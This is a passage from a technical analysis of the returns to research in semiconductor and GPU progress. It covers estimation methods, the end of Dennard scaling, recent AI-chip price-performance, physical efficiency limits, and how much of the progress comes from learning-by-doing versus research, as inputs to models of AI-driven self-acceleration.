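Davidson's calculation does not require a value for λ, since under steady growth the ratio of growth rates equals λ/β whatever λ is. When the growth of research changes, the ratio can differ from λ/β by an amount that depends on λ. Suppose research growth again slows from 10% to 4%, but with λ = 0.5. Progress depends on the running total of I^λ, where I is annual research. Growth in I^λ now slows from 5% to 2%, and the starting total is 20 years' worth of current effort instead of 10, so the total takes longer to adjust. If the true r is 5, output is still growing at 33.5% twenty years after the slowdown, compared with 27.4% when λ is 1. Cumulative spending is growing at 5.5% in both cases, so the ratio is 6.1 instead of 5. With λ = 0.14 it would be 7.9.

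Chip research has slowed in roughly this way, so a low λ would mean Davidson's figures are too high. If the bias were as large as in this example, an estimate of 5.2 would mean a true r of about 4.3 with λ = 0.5 and about 3.3 with λ = 0.14.

The value 0.14 comes from *GATE*, which uses it for chip research but derives it from an estimate for a chess program. Erdil and colleagues estimated a λ of about 0.4 for that program. *GATE* multiplies this by 0.35 because an increase in research spending produces a smaller proportional increase in research labour.

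Anyone willing to assume a value for λ can avoid guessing the starting total. Erdil and colleagues show that output at three dates is then enough to find β. In the notation used earlier, with the dates numbered 0, 1 and 2:

(A₂^β − A₀^β) / (A₁^β − A₀^β) = (sum of I^λ from date 0 to date 2) / (sum of I^λ from date 0 to date 1)

Applying this equation to Davidson's growth rates for 1970, 2008 and 2018, with λ = 1, gives a β of about 0.24 and an r of about 4.1, well below the 6.7 that Davidson gets from the same data. Price-performance rose so much before 2008 that its 1970 level hardly affects the equation, so the estimate of r depends almost entirely on 2008 to 2018, for which Davidson's ratio is 4.3. Fitting all three dates also requires a starting total only about a tenth as large as the one behind Davidson's growth rates. A single constant r does not describe the whole period well.

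### How far the data can support an estimate

Erdil and colleagues call dividing the growth rates the "naive method", cite Davidson's work as an example, and recommend it only for rough estimates. One problem is the amount of data. The law of motion has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), and each interval between two dates supplies one equation, so finding all three takes at least four dates, and more if the data are noisy. Davidson's long-run series has only three dates. Setting λ to 1 leaves two unknowns for the two intervals, so the model fits exactly and no data are left to test it.

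Data from more dates help only if research and output do not move together. Erdil and colleagues fitted the law of motion to the US productivity data, in which research and output are very closely correlated. They used maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. This gave a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51), neither of which is very informative on its own.

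The best estimate of r was 0.245, close to the simple ratio of growth rates. Repeating the fit 100 times with a bootstrap, which simulates how much an estimate would vary between samples, gave r a standard error of 17.4. In six of the 100 runs λ was negative, which would mean that more research slowed progress. Without those runs, r was 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056.

The narrow range for r therefore depends on assuming that research drives progress, an assumption the productivity data barely support. A statistical test could not rule out that research had no effect (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues say that a similar criticism applies to the other fields in the Moore's law study. It is hard to believe that transistors would have shrunk without research, so the assumption is safer for chips than for the whole economy. But that does not show how much of the progress came from the research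 counted in the chosen series.

The naive method fails most clearly on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers publish detailed records of its improvement. Erdil and colleagues measured output as the computing power needed for a given standard of play, and input as the number of tests run each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4. Maximum likelihood gave an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, from a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. This estimate is slightly below the threshold of one rather than well above it, although the difference from one is not statistically significant.

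If the naive method overstated r for chips by the same factor, 5.2 would become 1.8, but there is no particular reason to expect the same factor. The number of Stockfish tests changed erratically, and the program improved abruptly in 2020 when it adopted a neural network to evaluate positions. The naive ratio for Stockfish also used current testing, while Davidson used cumulative research. Erdil and colleagues did not fit their models to any chip data, so their results do not directly give a correction for chips.

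Even the Stockfish estimate has a weakness that better curve-fitting cannot remove. People may choose to do more research when they expect faster progress. Suppose a new lithography technique makes the next decade of chip research look promising, so firms raise their budgets. A statistical fit might then overstate the effect of the larger budgets by including progress that the technique would have brought anyway. Firms might also raise their budgets because progress is becoming harder, in which case the fit would understate the effect of research.

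The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects progress only through research spending. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish but found none suitable. Using a ratio of long-run growth rates is less vulnerable to this problem, because the law of motion applies regardless of why firms spent the money. But this method still assumes that nothing outside the research series drives progress.

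That assumption is doubtful for chips. Discoveries in other fields, better scientific instruments and more computing power for experiments can all speed up research, and production experience may lower costs without any research. If these other causes grew alongside research budgets, the estimate of r is too high, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of research spending in the data.

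### How wide the range becomes

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four fields of software for which they had only one measurement of progress over a long period. They used Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it as data come in. Their starting range for r was deliberately wide, with 90% of the probability between about 0.03 and 37.5. They measured the amount of research by the number of people publishing papers in each field.

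| Software field | Ratio of growth rates | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error, logic solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, and linear programming finds the best solution under linear constraints. The medians are close to the simple ratios or somewhat below them. The intervals are wide, with upper ends 3 to 13 times their lower ends. Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this software evidence inconclusive but still recommends preparing for returns high enough to sustain accelerating growth.

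The interval of 4.7 to 5.7 from the GPU data is much too narrow to represent the full uncertainty about r, since it reflects only the scatter of GPU prices and speeds. The bottom of each software interval is further below its simple ratio. As a rough illustration, reducing the chip ratio of 5.2 by the same proportions shows that r could be as low as 2.9 with the smallest reduction and 0.8 with the largest. These are not estimates for chips, which have longer and better records of both progress and spending. But even the software intervals assume that the model is correct and that the analyst counted the right research.

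### Checklist for a published value of r

- Check whether the author defines r as λ/β, 1/β or something else.
- Find out what the output series measures. Transistor counts, speed per dollar and computation per watt grow at different rates.
- See which firms' research the estimate includes, and whether the coverage changes over time.
- Look at the deflator. Consumer prices usually give a lower r than wages.
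- Check whether the input is annual or cumulative. If research growth has slowed, dividing by annual growth gives too high an r.
- For cumulative input, look for the assumed starting total. Too small a total makes research appear to grow faster and lowers r.
- Make sure that both growth rates are continuous. If output grows faster than research, year-on-year rates overstate r.
- If research growth changed during the period, look for results with several values of λ.
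- Ask what the error range covers. A range that reflects only the output trend leaves out errors in the research series, missing causes of progress, and the possibility that r itself has changed.

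## Whether the returns have held across eras

Davidson's data suggest that returns to research fell between 1970 and 2018, a change that a single estimate of r for the whole period would not show. The returns parameter, r, was about 7.1 between 1970 and 2008 and about 4.3 between 2008 and 2018. Measurements from 2023 to 2025 give values between about 3 and 8, but they cover too short a period to show whether returns have recovered. From any of its central estimates, r would have to fall by at least three quarters to reach the self-acceleration threshold of one, though physical limits could eventually push it that low.

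### How much of the slowdown came from lower returns

| Period | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Growth in cumulative research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% a year | 8.5% a year | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% a year | 5.4% a year | 4.3 |

Price-performance growth slowed by 38 percentage points between the two periods. If r had stayed at 7.1, slower research growth alone would have cut price-performance growth from 61% to about 38%, a drop of 23 points. If research had kept growing at 8.5% and only r had fallen, price-performance growth would have dropped to about 37%, a drop of 24 points. Because the two factors multiply, there is no unique way to divide the slowdown between them. Averaging the two calculations attributes about half of it to each.

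The fall in r depends heavily on the price-performance value for 2008. An overestimate would make returns look too high before that year and too low after it. But the 2008 value would have to be nearly four times too high to explain the entire fall.

If the assumed total of research before 1970 were halved, cumulative research would grow by 10.3% a year up to 2008, and the early r would fall to 5.9. For r to be roughly equal in both periods, the pre-1970 total would have to be only about one year of research at the 1970 rate. The law of motion would then imply that price-performance was growing at a continuous rate of about 400% a year in 1970, far faster than anything in the data. Returns therefore probably fell, though perhaps by less than the table shows.

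This assumes that λ is 1. If λ is lower, the ratio of the two growth rates should have risen after research slowed. It fell instead, so the underlying decline in returns would be larger than the measured one.

### The end of Dennard scaling

For about three decades, chipmakers made transistors faster by making them smaller. Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, describes how this worked. If a new manufacturing process shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 70% of its old size and lowers the voltage in proportion, the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The energy per switch, which is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, falls to about a third (0.7³). The transistor therefore draws only half as much power, even when it switches 1.4 times as often. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip does about 2.8 times as much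 work without using more power or producing more heat.

This stopped in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and it leaks more at lower voltages because the gap between on and off is smaller. At room temperature, cutting that current tenfold takes a drop of at least 60 millivolts in the voltage that controls the transistor. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) describes this as a thermodynamic limit that no new material or shape can get around in transistors of this type.

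*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites figures showing that leakage power rose from about 0.01% of switching power when a chip's smallest features measured 1 micrometre to about 10% at 0.1 micrometres. (CMOS is the circuit technology behind nearly all processors.) In the 2010s, a new transistor shape called the FinFET reduced leakage by orders of magnitude, but chips still run at about 0.7 volts.

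Because voltages no longer fall, a chip with more and faster transistors would overheat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that clock speeds have stayed between 1 and 5 gigahertz since the mid-2000s. Energy efficiency doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, but has since doubled only about every 2.7 years.

### What replaced it

Designers turned to chips that do more operations at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, trace the changes at NVIDIA. From 2006, its GPUs had groups of identical cores that applied the same instruction to many pieces of data. In 2016, the company added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 32-bit arithmetic and takes up less of the chip. A year later, it added Tensor Cores, specialised units for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. Each of the first Tensor Cores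 did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle.

Packaging improved too. In 2016, NVIDIA began using high-bandwidth memory in its datacenter GPUs, which more than doubled how fast they could fetch data. The Blackwell generation of 2024 joined separate pieces of silicon, called dies, into one processor, because single dies were approaching the largest size that lithography machines can print.

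In slides on the National Academies website, NVIDIA breaks down a roughly 5,000-fold gain over 12 years in how fast a single chip can run AI models.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32-bit down to 4-bit | 32 | 5.0 |
| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Better manufacturing processes | 3 | 1.6 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros in the data) | 2 | 1.0 |
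| More silicon per chip | 2 | 1.0 |

Better manufacturing, the traditional source of progress, provided only 1.6 of about 12 doublings. Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) gives an earlier version of this breakdown, with a 1,000-fold gain over ten years that includes a factor of 16 from number formats and 2.5 from manufacturing. Nearly all of the further fivefold gain therefore came from halving precision once more and doubling the silicon. Extra silicon costs money, so it raises performance per dollar much less than performance per chip.

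System prices show the same shift. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare NVIDIA's eight-GPU A100 server, from about 2020, with its H100 successor, from about 2023. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought slightly fewer transistors in the newer server but 2.1 times as much computation.

r for GPUs was still about 5.2 between 2006 and 2022, almost entirely after Dennard scaling ended. Returns were this high even though, as Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally says that every new processor now takes fresh invention, whereas engineers a generation ago could rely on the physics of smaller, faster chips.

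### Measurements from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI has since combined chip sales, prices and performance for 24 AI chips. It finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, which is a continuous growth rate of 40%. This trend gives more weight to chips that buyers spent more on, whereas the earlier GPU trend gives each model the same weight.

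Spending on the research behind these chips has grown faster in the 2020s than it did in the 2010s. The semiconductor industry spent $58.9 billion on R&D in 2017, according to I-Connect007's *Top 10 Semiconductor R&D Spenders Increase Outlays 6% in 2017*, and $68.4 billion in 2020, according to Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record*. TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024) puts Intel's $16.0 billion at 16% of the industry's R&D in 2023, which implies a total of about $100 billion, already more than the $89.3 billion that the Evertiq article forecast for 2025. After inflation, spending grew by about 3% a year from 2017 to 2020 and about 7% a year from 2020 to 2023.

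TechSpot reports that the 20 largest chip companies raised their R&D spending by another 17% in 2024, to nearly $99 billion. After inflation, that is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 13%.

Cumulative research responds slowly to increases in annual spending. If cumulative research was growing by 5.4% a year in 2020, and annual spending grew by 13% in both 2024 and 2025, then cumulative research grew by about 6% a year from 2023 to 2025. A narrower count that gives more weight to AI chip designers would grow faster, since NVIDIA raised its R&D spending by 47% in 2024, while TSMC raised its by 8.8%. The table therefore shows r for two growth rates of cumulative research.

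| Growth in performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | Continuous rate | r if research grew 6% a year | r if research grew 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (low end of 90% interval) | 31% | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 49% (best estimate) | 40% | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 66% (high end of 90% interval) | 51% | 8.4 | 5.1 |

For r to have been as low as 1, cumulative research would have had to grow by 40% a year.

### Why three years prove little

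Progress was uneven within the three years. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. With cumulative research growing at 6% a year, r would be about 1 before mid-2024 and over 11 afterward. The underlying returns to research surely didn't change that much. The average depends heavily on where in the product cycle the series starts and stops, and Blackwell also drew on research from before 2023.

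Measured price-performance can rise without any technical progress if spending shifts from NVIDIA's chips to chips like Google's. Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include a large profit margin. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300.

Del Sozzo and colleagues cover a much longer period, with data on 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They found prices for only about two thirds of them. Performance per dollar rose by 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31% in 32-bit arithmetic, before adjusting for inflation. If inflation was about 2.5% a year and cumulative research grew at Davidson's rate of 5.4%, r is about 6.8 for 16-bit and 5.5 for 32-bit. These figures give no sign that returns to GPU research have fallen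 below Davidson's 5.2.

The rate at which a GPU can move data to and from its memory, per dollar of purchase price, rose much more slowly, by 7.8% a year. By the same calculation, this gives an r of about 1.8. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that memory may become a bottleneck for work that moves a lot of data. Peak arithmetic speed overstates progress in such work, so an r based on it is too high. The right value for AI researchers is below 5, by an amount that depends on how much of their programs' running time is spent waiting for memory.

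### Gains that cannot continue indefinitely

Lower precision has been the largest source of gains in NVIDIA's breakdown, but it has little room left to continue. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that precision can keep falling, because numbers with fewer bits are also less useful.

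An r that includes gains from new low-precision formats will overstate future returns. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the cost of 16-bit computing power falls by 30% a year, or 41% a year when counting each of these formats as progress. Performance per dollar therefore grows at a continuous rate of 36% a year in the first case and 53% in the second, so including the new formats raises r by about half.

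Epoch AI's 49% largely avoids this problem, because its performance measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. A chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision gets the same score. One exception is NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300, which Del Sozzo and colleagues say is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. By the end of 2025, the GB300 accounted for over half of spending on AI chips. If it offered no more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the GB200, the fitted trend would fall from 40% to 36% a year, and r would fall from 6.6 to 5.9 with 6% research growth.

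Sparsity is also a one-time gain. NVIDIA's version doubles a chip's speed only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Specialisation probably has more gains left. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need. Removing all that overhead would provide a little over three more doublings, but the chip would lose most of its flexibility.

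Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected in 2023 that all remaining gains together would improve computation per dollar by 10 to 100 times over 15 years. They pointed out that TSMC's next two manufacturing generations were projected to raise transistor density by only 30% and then just over 10%, after gains of 74% to 88% in the previous three. They also gave little weight to the possibility that AI would speed up progress. Even so, their forecast amounts to growth of 15% to 31% a year, which implies an r between 2.6 and 5.1 if cumulative research grows by 6% a year.

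### How much room physics leaves

Unless electricity gets cheaper, chips can become cheaper to run only by using less energy per operation. Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS processors by adding up the least energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. They found leakage small enough to ignore. None of the inputs is known precisely, so they drew many combinations of values from plausible ranges.

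The central estimate is that energy efficiency can reach about 207 times the H100's, which is 7.7 doublings, with a 50% chance that progress stops before that point. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the limit could easily be 40 times or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

Price-performance has somewhat more room to improve than energy efficiency, because most of the cost of computing today is the chip. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. If chips became free and electricity prices stayed the same, the cost of computing would fall to an eleventh. Combined with the 207-fold gain in energy efficiency, this gives a ceiling of about 2,300 times the H100's price-performance, or about 11 doublings.

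With r at 5.2, cumulative research would need to grow only about 4.4-fold to produce 11 doublings. A fully automated research force could do that much research within years, so r would have to fall as chips approached the ceiling. Takeoff models often include such a decline.

### Whether new kinds of computing could restore returns

The ceiling applies only to conventional digital chips. Ho and colleagues exclude optical and analog computing, chips that process data inside memory, and reversible computing, which recovers most of the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. If one of these replaced CMOS, it could start far from its own limits, and research on it could bring high returns for a while.

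Earlier changes in technology offer some support for this. Epoch AI cites an estimate that processor price-performance has risen tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, a period in which computers moved from vacuum tubes to single transistors and then to integrated circuits. The estimate does not measure how much research these gains took, so it cannot show that r recovered after each change.

A new technology also has to overtake silicon before it improves price-performance. Until then, research on it adds to the input but not to the output, which lowers r. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) reports that Q.ANT has released an optical AI chip and expects to match and then exceed CMOS within a few years, though this forecast is the company's own roadmap for a first product. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more pessimistic, because the transistor replacements now in research laboratories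 aim for twofold improvements and a trillion-dollar industry would have to switch over to any successor. They accept that a completely different technology could remove the limits.

### How far r would have to fall

To reach 1, r would have to fall by 77% from 4.3 or by 85% from 6.6. At r = 1, research growth of 6% a year would double price-performance every 11.6 years, compared with every 1.7 years in Epoch AI's recent data.

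The earlier decline in returns was much slower than this. From the middle of Davidson's first period to the middle of the second, price-performance doubled about 18 times and r fell by 40%. Three more 40% falls would bring r to about 1, which would take more than 50 doublings at the same pace. Conventional chips have room for only about 11 more doublings, so the physical ceiling would bring r down to 1 long before the historical trend did.

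As a simple illustration, suppose r falls by the same amount with each doubling, from 5.2 at the H100 to zero at the ceiling. It would reach 1 after about nine doublings, when chips were about 500 times better than the H100. If the energy limit were one standard deviation lower, r would reach 1 when chips were about 140 times better.

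## Telling research apart from accumulated production

The estimates of r so far attribute all the improvement in chips to research, although some of it may have come from experience in making them. With a typical estimate of the effect of experience, and cumulative chip output growing by 40% a year, r for GPUs would fall from 5.2 to about 2.8. Cumulative output would have to grow by about 71% a year to bring r down to the self-acceleration threshold of one.

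### Wright's law and the learning rate

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given model of airplane falls as a power of the number already built. Economists have since found similar patterns in many products and call the relationship Wright's law, or the experience curve. If c is the cost of one unit and Z is cumulative output, then:

c = c₀ · Z^(−b)

Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by the same percentage each time, which is called the learning rate. With b at about 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. A chip that costs $100 after one million units would then cost $80 after two million and $64 after four million. Price-performance rises as the cost falls, so it grows in proportion to Z^b.

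The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which workers and engineers find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. In a chip factory, the gain comes mostly from a higher yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90% of a new chip's output may be faulty at first, and that the faulty share can later fall below 10%. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth.

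Engineers use information from each production run to adjust the process and raise the yield. IBM, for example, made the same memory chip at a German and an American plant. Its engineers regularly compared what was lowering the yield at each plant and quickly copied improvements from one to the other. Better photomasks, the templates that carry the circuit pattern, also raise the yield.

Factories also save money by using their equipment more fully. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of building a chip factory at about $2 billion. Irwin and Klenow cite industry figures in which factories used between 43% and 78% of their capacity from 1978 to 1992. Moving from 43% to 78% would cut the equipment cost of each wafer by 45%. This saving depends on current output rather than experience, and it disappears when orders fall,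 but it looks much like learning while output is growing steadily.

### Learning rates in chip manufacturing

Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, using quarterly prices and shipments for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. They had no data on production costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using a model in which firms with a larger market share charge a larger markup. Separating costs from markups matters because prices also fall when competitors enter and profits shrink, which is easy to mistake for learning.

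The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27% across the generations. A firm learned about three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a competitor making one. But competitors together made so many more chips that their output added more to each firm's experience.

Experience with one generation of chips made a meaningful difference to the next in only two of seven cases, and none in the two most recent generations. This weakens learning as an explanation of long-run progress, which depends on new generations of chips. If experience starts from zero each time, costs fall during a chip's few years on the market, but the next chip starts again with a low yield. When generations are compared at the same stage of their lives, learning then adds to progress only if later generations sell in larger numbers. For example, if each generation sells twice as many chips as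 the one three years before it, a 20% learning rate adds 7.4 percentage points a year to the growth of price-performance.

Newer evidence suggests stronger learning, but the estimate has changed greatly between versions of the same paper. In the February 2026 revision, Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 22%. They also find that experience with one manufacturing technology helps a factory with others, and that learning spreads between countries. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024) summarises an earlier version, in which the estimated rate was only 3.4%, or 4.7% after including a firm's experience with its other technologies.

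Much of the gap may come from how the two figures account for learning across borders. Goldberg and colleagues say that learning looks much weaker when they leave out this cross-border learning. Since r compares the whole industry's research with the whole industry's progress, it should include learning that firms share, which favours the higher figure. But the estimate is uncertain because it depends so much on the model. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM, also finds less learning after allowing for firms that make several products.

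People in the industry often quote a learning rate of 28%, which has a weaker basis. Irwin and Klenow trace it to a comparison of average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975 that did not account for anything else affecting prices.

### Why the usual data cannot separate the causes

Research, output and time all moved together. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if costs fall exponentially and cumulative output grows exponentially, Wright's law will fit whatever caused the fall in costs. Suppose costs fall by 28% a year while cumulative output, Z, grows by 40%. Cost is then proportional to Z^(−0.7), which looks like a learning rate of 38%, even if manufacturers learned nothing from production.

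Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted several formulas to the early years and used them to predict costs in the later ones. Wright's law predicted best, but a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two formulas made similar predictions.

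Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that used both cumulative output and time. It fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors when predicting the future, so they dropped it from the comparison. A formula with two causes can fit the data closely even when its estimates of how much each cause contributed are almost arbitrary.

The problem is worse for cumulative output than for annual output, because adding up production smooths its ups and downs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows this mathematically and gives figures for transistors over 38 years. Their cost fell by 50% a year and their cumulative output grew by 58%, both as continuous rates. The fitted value of b is 0.85, which means a learning rate of 45%. Multiplying 0.85 by 58% gives 49%, so if production is credited with that much of the 50% fall in cost, almost none is left to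 credit to research. The calculation behind the GPU figure of 5.2 makes the opposite assumption, crediting all of the improvement to research.

Lower costs can also cause higher production, since people buy more chips when chips get cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain this with a model from William Nordhaus. Suppose, for example, that research lowers costs by 20% a year and production has no effect on them. Irwin and Klenow assume that a 1% cut in price raises sales of memory chips by 1.8%, so lower prices would raise sales by 36% a year. If demand also grows by 10% a year for other reasons, output grows by 46%. Fitting Wright's law to these numbers gives a b of 20/46, or 0.43, and a learning rate of 26%, even though the true rate is zero.

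Adding a time trend should account for any progress that does not depend on production, but it often makes the estimates unstable. When Irwin and Klenow added one, the average learning rate barely changed, at 18%, but the rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1.3% and the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19% to 31.5%. They also cite work by Harald Gruber that found no significant learning in DRAM after accounting for time and current output.

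A time trend does not measure research either. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a finding by Magee and co-authors that technologies kept improving exponentially even when their patent counts did not grow exponentially. If patents track research, something besides the technology's own research must have contributed to the improvement. But patents are a crude measure of research, and the finding gives no reason to credit production rather than discoveries in other fields.

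### What wartime production showed

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, economists need a case in which production rose and fell for reasons largely unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues used American military production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs largely determined orders. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling anyway, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

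Lafond and colleagues estimated the effects of experience and time together in three sets of data.

| Data | Share of cost decline from the time trend | Remainder, from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 54% | 46% |

They conclude that the two mattered about equally. If experience had the same share in GPU progress, and research accounted for the rest, r would be between 1.7 and 3.1.

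Experience probably accounts for a smaller share of the improvement in chips, because wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while much of the progress in GPUs has come from changing the design. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly data on research for each product. They note that if research lowered costs, their estimates for both time and experience are probably too high. They doubt that this explains their results, because much military research aimed at better products rather than cheaper ones.

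The wartime data do not fully separate the effects of experience and time, because the two still had a correlation of between 0.59 and 0.86. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out their original result.

### Dividing GPU progress between research and production

If research and production each have their own effect, the growth of price-performance is the sum of the two:

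growth of A = r · (growth of cumulative research) + b · (growth of cumulative production)

For GPUs, price-performance grew by 28% a year and cumulative research by 5.4%. If, for illustration, the learning rate were 20% and cumulative output grew by 40% a year, production would account for 0.32 × 40, or about 13, of the 28 percentage points. Research would account for the other 15, and dividing that by 5.4 gives an r of about 2.8.

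With the measured transistor output growth of 58% a year, production would explain 19 points and r would be 1.7. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* also gives a growth rate of 63% a year for DRAM, which would lower r to 1.4. The next table repeats the calculation for several learning rates.

| Learning rate | b | r if output grew 40% a year | r if output grew 58% a year | Output growth at which r is 1 |
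|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 0.05 | 4.8 | 4.7 | over 450% a year |
| 20% | 0.32 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 71% a year |
| 22% | 0.36 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 64% a year |
| 28% | 0.47 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 48% a year |

These are continuous rates, so growth of 71% means that cumulative output slightly more than doubles every year.

The 58% column probably overstates the role of production, because it mixes two units. Irwin and Klenow measured learning per chip, for chips of a given capacity, whereas 58% is the growth rate of transistor output. Much of that growth came from research that put more transistors on each chip. If the number of transistors per chip grew by 35% a year, as in the Moore's law study, the number of chips grew by only about 23%. Production would then explain about 7 points of GPU progress, leaving an r of 3.8.

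The periods do not match either, since the transistor data come from sources published before 2010 and the GPU trend begins in 2006. Davidson's figures for 1970–2008 fit the transistor data more closely, with price-performance growing by 61% a year and cumulative research by 8.5%. Subtracting the same 19 points for production lowers r from 7.1 to about 5. Production makes less difference in those decades because price-performance was growing much faster.

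For AI chips in the last few years, the result depends on which past production counts as experience. Epoch AI's data show price-performance growing by 40% a year from 2023 to 2025. With cumulative research growing by 6% a year and a 20% learning rate, r would be 1 only if cumulative output grew 2.9-fold each year. A new product line can grow that fast because it has so little past output. But a factory that starts making AI chips already has experience from making other chips. If that experience carries over, as Goldberg and colleagues find, cumulative output should include those other chips. It then grows much more slowly, and r is higher.

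### What this means for self-acceleration

If production caused part of past progress, automating research alone would bring smaller gains than an r of 5.2 implies. Suppose AI systems raised the growth of cumulative research to 30% a year. With an r of 5.2 and no effect from production, price-performance would grow by 156% a year and double every 5.3 months. With an r of 2.8 and cumulative output still growing by 40% a year, price-performance would grow by 97% a year and double every 8.6 months. If cumulative output grew by 80% instead, the doubling time would fall to 7.6 months.

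A loop that also expands production recovers part of the loss. If experience depends on the computing capacity produced, the simple loop's constant chip budget also buys more experience as price-performance rises, and progress accelerates when r + b exceeds 1, compared with about 3.1 for the illustrative GPU figures. If experience depends instead on the number of chips, and the price of a chip stays the same, a constant budget buys the same number every year. Each year's output then adds a smaller percentage to the total, learning fades, and progress accelerates only if r alone exceeds 1.

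Allowing for production therefore lowers r by 2.4, and the loop restores at most 0.3 of that unless spending on production rises. The difference arises because cumulative output grew about seven times as fast as cumulative research in the illustration. To contribute as much as before, output would have to keep growing seven times as fast as research. Once AI systems had sped up the research, that would require building factories at an extraordinary pace.

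### How much production learning is really research

Subtracting production's contribution assumes that it is separate from research, but in chip factories much of it may not be. To raise the yield, engineers trace defects to their causes and test changes to the process. Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that learning may require managers' attention as well as experience. They had no data on research that firms did after production began, so their 20% estimate includes gains from that research.

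Evidence from other industries supports the same conclusion. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of chemical products by Sinclair and co-authors, in which costs followed production experience most closely for products with their own process research projects. Companies have more reason to research a process they use heavily, so high output can lead to research and then to lower costs. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Funk and Magee showing that technologies improve significantly before commercial production starts, when there is little production experience to learn from.

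If firms already include this work in their R&D budgets, subtracting all of production's contribution also removes gains that came from research. Counting half of the 13 points as research would raise r from 2.8 to 4.0, and counting all of them would restore 5.2. If firms instead count the work as a manufacturing cost, adding it to the research data would change r only if spending on it had grown at a different rate from other research spending.

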